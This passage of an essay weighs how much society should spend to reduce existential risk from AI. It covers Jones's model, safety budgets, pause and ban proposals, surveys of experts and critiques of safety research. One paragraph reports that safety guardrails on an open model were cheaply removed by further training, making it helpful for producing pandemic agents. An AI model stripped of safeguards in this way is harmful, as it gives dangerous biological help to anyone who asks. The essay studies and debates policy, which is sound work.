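The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the well-being gained from the reduction in risk that the dollar buys. Jones rearranges this so that the ratio of mitigation to consumption equals three factors multiplied together:

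- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests at least 0.01.
- The risk still to be reduced is perhaps 1 per cent.
- The value of life is about 180 times a year's consumption, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year.

Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it does not depend on the figure of 10⁵² lives that made Matthews suspicious.

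To get a more exact answer, Jones has to assume how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In his baseline the risk is 1 per cent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. A second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left, and so on. He also reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives.

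With these values, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table gives some of the other cases Jones tried, each changing one assumption.

| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
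| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent and the portion of it that could be removed anywhere from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. Jones repeated these figures in slides in August 2025 and still concludes, in the abstract for the published chapter, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

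However, these percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation. He values removing all of the removable risk in the baseline at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, and it removes only two thirds of that risk. The discrepancy appears to arise because the equation counts the effect of ten years of spending on risk but only one year of lost consumption.

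Charging for all ten years makes mitigation ten times as expensive. The best share of national income to spend on it is then 15.8 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent, 8.3 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent, and zero at the baseline risk of 1 per cent. Many more of the simulated runs would also give zero. Large budgets could still be right, because the median estimate of existential risk in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. But someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent can't use these figures to justify spending a large part of national income.

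### When a non-negligible risk is not enough

Jones's public explanation of his results is close to Tegmark's sentence. "We don't quite know what the risk is," he told Gilson (2026), but because it is "there and not zero" and life is so valuable, people should want to act. But in his model, if the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other baseline values stay the same, the best amount to spend is nothing. Solving his condition for the risk shows that spending is worthwhile only above a threshold of about 0.24 per cent, or 1 in 420. If the cost is counted over all ten years of consumption, the threshold rises to about 2.4 per cent.

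In Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on mitigating a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction is worth less than a dollar of consumption, even though most people would call that risk non-negligible. Mitigation, unlike insurance, doesn't cover the whole loss, and in this baseline it achieves too little per dollar, with later dollars achieving even less than the first.

That result depends heavily on how much the first dollar reduces the risk, which the model does little to establish. Jones sets the effectiveness of spending by asking what an entire year's GDP would accomplish, then uses the same curve for budgets thousands of times smaller. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, his baseline implies that $1 billion a year for ten years would lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 900,000. Spending on small research fields often achieves more than such extrapolation suggests, because the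 first researchers can take the easiest problems. If a 1 per cent increase in spending cut the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level, however small the budget, some spending would be worthwhile at any risk above zero. The justified amount would shrink with the risk, as the homeowner's premium does.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis is more useful for judging a small budget. They propose a ten-year US government programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low official value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7 per cent a year, they estimate a benefit of $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, measured in years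 of life, would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if future generations counted for nothing.

The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is a judgement, though they think the true effect is probably five times larger. They also don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI safety and governance, which accounts for up to $10 billion of the programme's cost.

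By their method, and on the same values, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 65,000. If the baseline risk over the decade is 1 per cent, the work has to remove only about a 650th of it. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the level at which Jones's baseline justified no spending, the work has to remove about a 65th, which is still modest. If the risk is below 1 in 65,000, the $10 billion is not worth spending on these grounds even if it removes the risk completely. For a budget of this size, then, "non-negligible" has to mean at least 1 in 65,000, and in practice a good deal more, since no research programme will remove the whole risk.

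### What people spend now

Current budgets are much closer to Shulman and Thornley's figure than to Jones's. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* roughly estimates that the world spent $700 million to $1.25 billion on AI safety in 2025, more than half of it inside AI companies. Some of the companies' share pays for training methods that also make their products more useful, so spending purely on safety is probably lower. Philanthropic funding has grown quickly since. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026.

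These sums are about a hundred times Musk's gift of 2015, but the industry has also grown enormously. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Worldwide safety spending was less than half a per cent of that. One per cent of US GDP, the level that Jones thinks most cases justify, would be about $310 billion a year, more than all of that private investment. His baseline optimum would be about $4.9 trillion a year. For comparison, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by the economist Danial Lashkari, puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP.

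There are good reasons to expect the market to spend too little on safety. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, set them out in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A company that builds a more capable system keeps much of the profit, while the benefits of a safer one go largely to its rivals, to other countries and to people not yet born. Governments get little credit for preventing disasters. Insurers can price house fires, which strike about 1 house in 300 each year by Leigh's figure, but they have no record of human extinctions to work from. Leigh cites Jones's baseline as above 8 per cent of GDP, but that figure is the average of the simulations.

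Chevalier's asteroid figures fit this account. She calculates from what the United States has spent and the risk it has removed that the country implicitly valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses. One possible reason is that deflecting an asteroid protects every country, so each can leave others to pay. But Leigh's reasons apply to pandemics as much as to AI, and he treats the two together. They support spending more public money on preventing catastrophes in general, though they don't show how much of it should go to AI.

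Much of the premium Jones recommends could hardly be spent on research. The 4 per cent of GDP that he counts as spending on COVID-19 was mostly output that people gave up by staying at home. Lashkari doubted that one can separate investment in safety from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. A premium of several per cent of GDP would probably consist largely of output lost because companies built AI later or not at all.

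## From modest research spending to pauses and bans

Since 2023, the Future of Life Institute has asked for a kind of premium that consists of building AI later or not at all. Its early page had favoured speeding up safety research over impeding AI. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

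In the letter, the institute also requested public funding for technical safety research, adding to its original request. But the letter reversed the burden of proof. In his insurance sentence, Tegmark asks people to pay a little if they cannot dismiss the risk. Under the letter, developers may build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks are manageable.

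The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no end date. Stuart Russell, who had written with Tegmark in 2015 that the aim was not to slow AI research, signed it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition is conditional, but nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, so for now it works as a ban.

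The second condition is unrelated to insurance, since the public could refuse even a perfectly safe technology. In the institute's own American poll, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's summary was that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which is a looser reading of a different result, that only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development.

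### Have the risks grown?

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI are high, but the longest-running survey does not show them rising. A rise would be one reason to ask for more than modest research spending. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023.

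In the 2023 survey, conducted about six months after the pause letter, 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Tegmark was hoping for this agreement, but it did not extend to the pace of progress. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about the future, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 38 per cent a faster one.

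Such estimates can vary with who responds and how the question is asked. The survey's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. It also describes a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether the question came with examples of very unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In a different survey, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3 per cent of AI researchers named extinction as their main worry. That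 result is compatible with the others, because someone can put the risk at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

Newer studies report higher probabilities for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, and five of them more than 10 per cent even with practical precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, either of which humanity would survive. All this easily supports a modest research budget, but it isn't evidence that the risk of extinction has grown since Tegmark wrote.

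Expectations about timing have changed more. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AI able to match people at almost any task was possible "and sooner than many expected". In Grace and colleagues' survey later that year, researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasters have since had trouble keeping up with progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. While the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

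The speed of AI progress matters to the argument because safety research takes time. Tegmark's page warned that some safety problems might take decades to solve, which was a reason to start early. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a larger research budget may not produce the answers in time, but delaying AI development might give researchers long enough to find them.

A later survey by the same forecasters gives this some support. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. However, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and rivals the best humans in the rapid one. A pause would lower the risk by the full difference only if it kept AI at the assistant's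 level or if people used the extra time well.

### Doubts about research as protection

The insurance argument assumes that safety research protects. Some philosophers have argued that it could do the reverse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

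1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous with time.

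One reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that achieving near-perfect safety is much harder than causing damage, and that even a brief lapse would be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect for ever, but they don't make failure certain.

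A better reply is that the argument compares only first falls. A climber who breaks an ankle at four feet can recover and start up the rock again. An early AI failure therefore helps only if it persuades people to stop or to proceed more carefully, and Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. If people can learn to stop from a disaster of that size, they could also decide to stop beforehand. So the argument makes a better case for stopping AI development than for withholding safety work, and the paper mentions bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

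The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a more practical objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities because it also makes the systems easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race among companies to build superintelligence.

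Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power AI gives people, whether or not anyone loses control of the AI. An obedient system could help a doomsday cult design a virus. A system with safeguards might refuse, but they are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay. He argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, so his method had brought powerful AI forward only slightly, and that researchers needed simple techniques that worked before they could tackle harder problems. This is a strong defence of one technique but not of the whole field, because each new method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more profitable. Nielsen's point works best as a test for choosing projects, since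 research that exposes a model's dangerous abilities does less for sales than research that makes it a better assistant. Nielsen does not conclude that people should leave AI unaligned, but he would rather they strengthened governance and defences outside the companies.

### What a larger premium requires

Suppose the homeowner from the earlier example, whose $500,000 in wealth includes a $400,000 house, has to pay $50,000 a year instead of a few hundred dollars. With logarithmic utility, she should pay that for full insurance only if the yearly chance of fire is above about 6.5 per cent. If the $50,000 buys a device that only halves the risk, the chance must be above about 21 per cent. Even a risk that is far from negligible may not justify a premium this large.

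A serious halt to AI would require large sacrifices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what one might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a level that several existing models exceed. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and governments would outlaw some research. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months,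 so pausing alone would be like buying an insurance policy with a high premium and very little cover.

Jones studied what society would give up in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a year before his model of safety spending. In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society can stop whenever it likes, which ends both the growth and the risk. It should stop when

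*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ

Here *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts *v* at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With these numbers, society should stop when *v* reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion.

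| Coefficient | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, *g*/δ is only 5, and society should not start at all. So if AI's only benefit is more consumption, moderately cautious people should accept very little risk of extinction for it.

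The answer changes if AI also lets people live longer. When Jones supposed that AI would halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the one-off risk of extinction worth accepting rose to roughly 25 to 30 per cent, even for people with a coefficient of 2 or 3. They are then weighing the risk of death against the chance of a longer life, which doesn't become less valuable as they get richer. Unlike a homeowner buying insurance, who gives up only money, a society that halts AI may also give up medical advances.

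In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without it. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then building it lengthens the average life unless the chance of disaster is above about 97 per cent. This calculation counts only people who already exist, and it compares building superintelligence with never building it, rather than with pausing. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a year's delay is therefore worth it on Bostrom's way of counting if it lowers that chance by at least about two thirds of a percentage point. Bostrom favours a short pause in many cases, once the system exists and people can test it.

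The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as in Thornley's story of the coin. A 10 per cent baseline risk does not justify a pause if companies just wait for it to end. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They are right to criticise how little protection there is. But the comparison supports a halt only if a halt would work and no less drastic measure would be enough. They argue for both of those points separately.

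The best-known advocates of a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that disaster is likely, so they don't rely on the insurance argument. In their 2025 book, they predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they write that they don't ask for certainty and that they approve of society taking justified risks. They deny that their argument is that "there's some tiny amount of risk that's hard to dispel", and compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, whose passengers would not be stopping to check the seatbelts. If they are right, a ban is justified even if it requires almost any other sacrifice, and the case for it doesn't need an argument about small probabilities. But they have to persuade people that disaster is the likely result, and most of the researchers in Grace and colleagues'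 survey did not think it was.

### Protection without an agreed probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that there are no comparable past events from which to calculate the risk and no tested theory from which to derive it, so the estimates rest on forecasters' personal judgement. Axios similarly wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds".

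In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. This includes better computer security, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of AI accidents. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless, because crime and epidemics can happen without it. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand can therefore support the same programme, as Tegmark hoped they would support research. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on those developers.

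Resilience still costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it, but a rough judgement is enough when the measures are cheap and useful anyway. Resilience is weakest against the most extreme disasters. Most of it is what Ehrlich and Becker called self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, and it presupposes that people survive the first blow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limit because they doubt that AI will gain enough power over the world to make a single failure final. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to gain that much power, and in their view better defences would not help.
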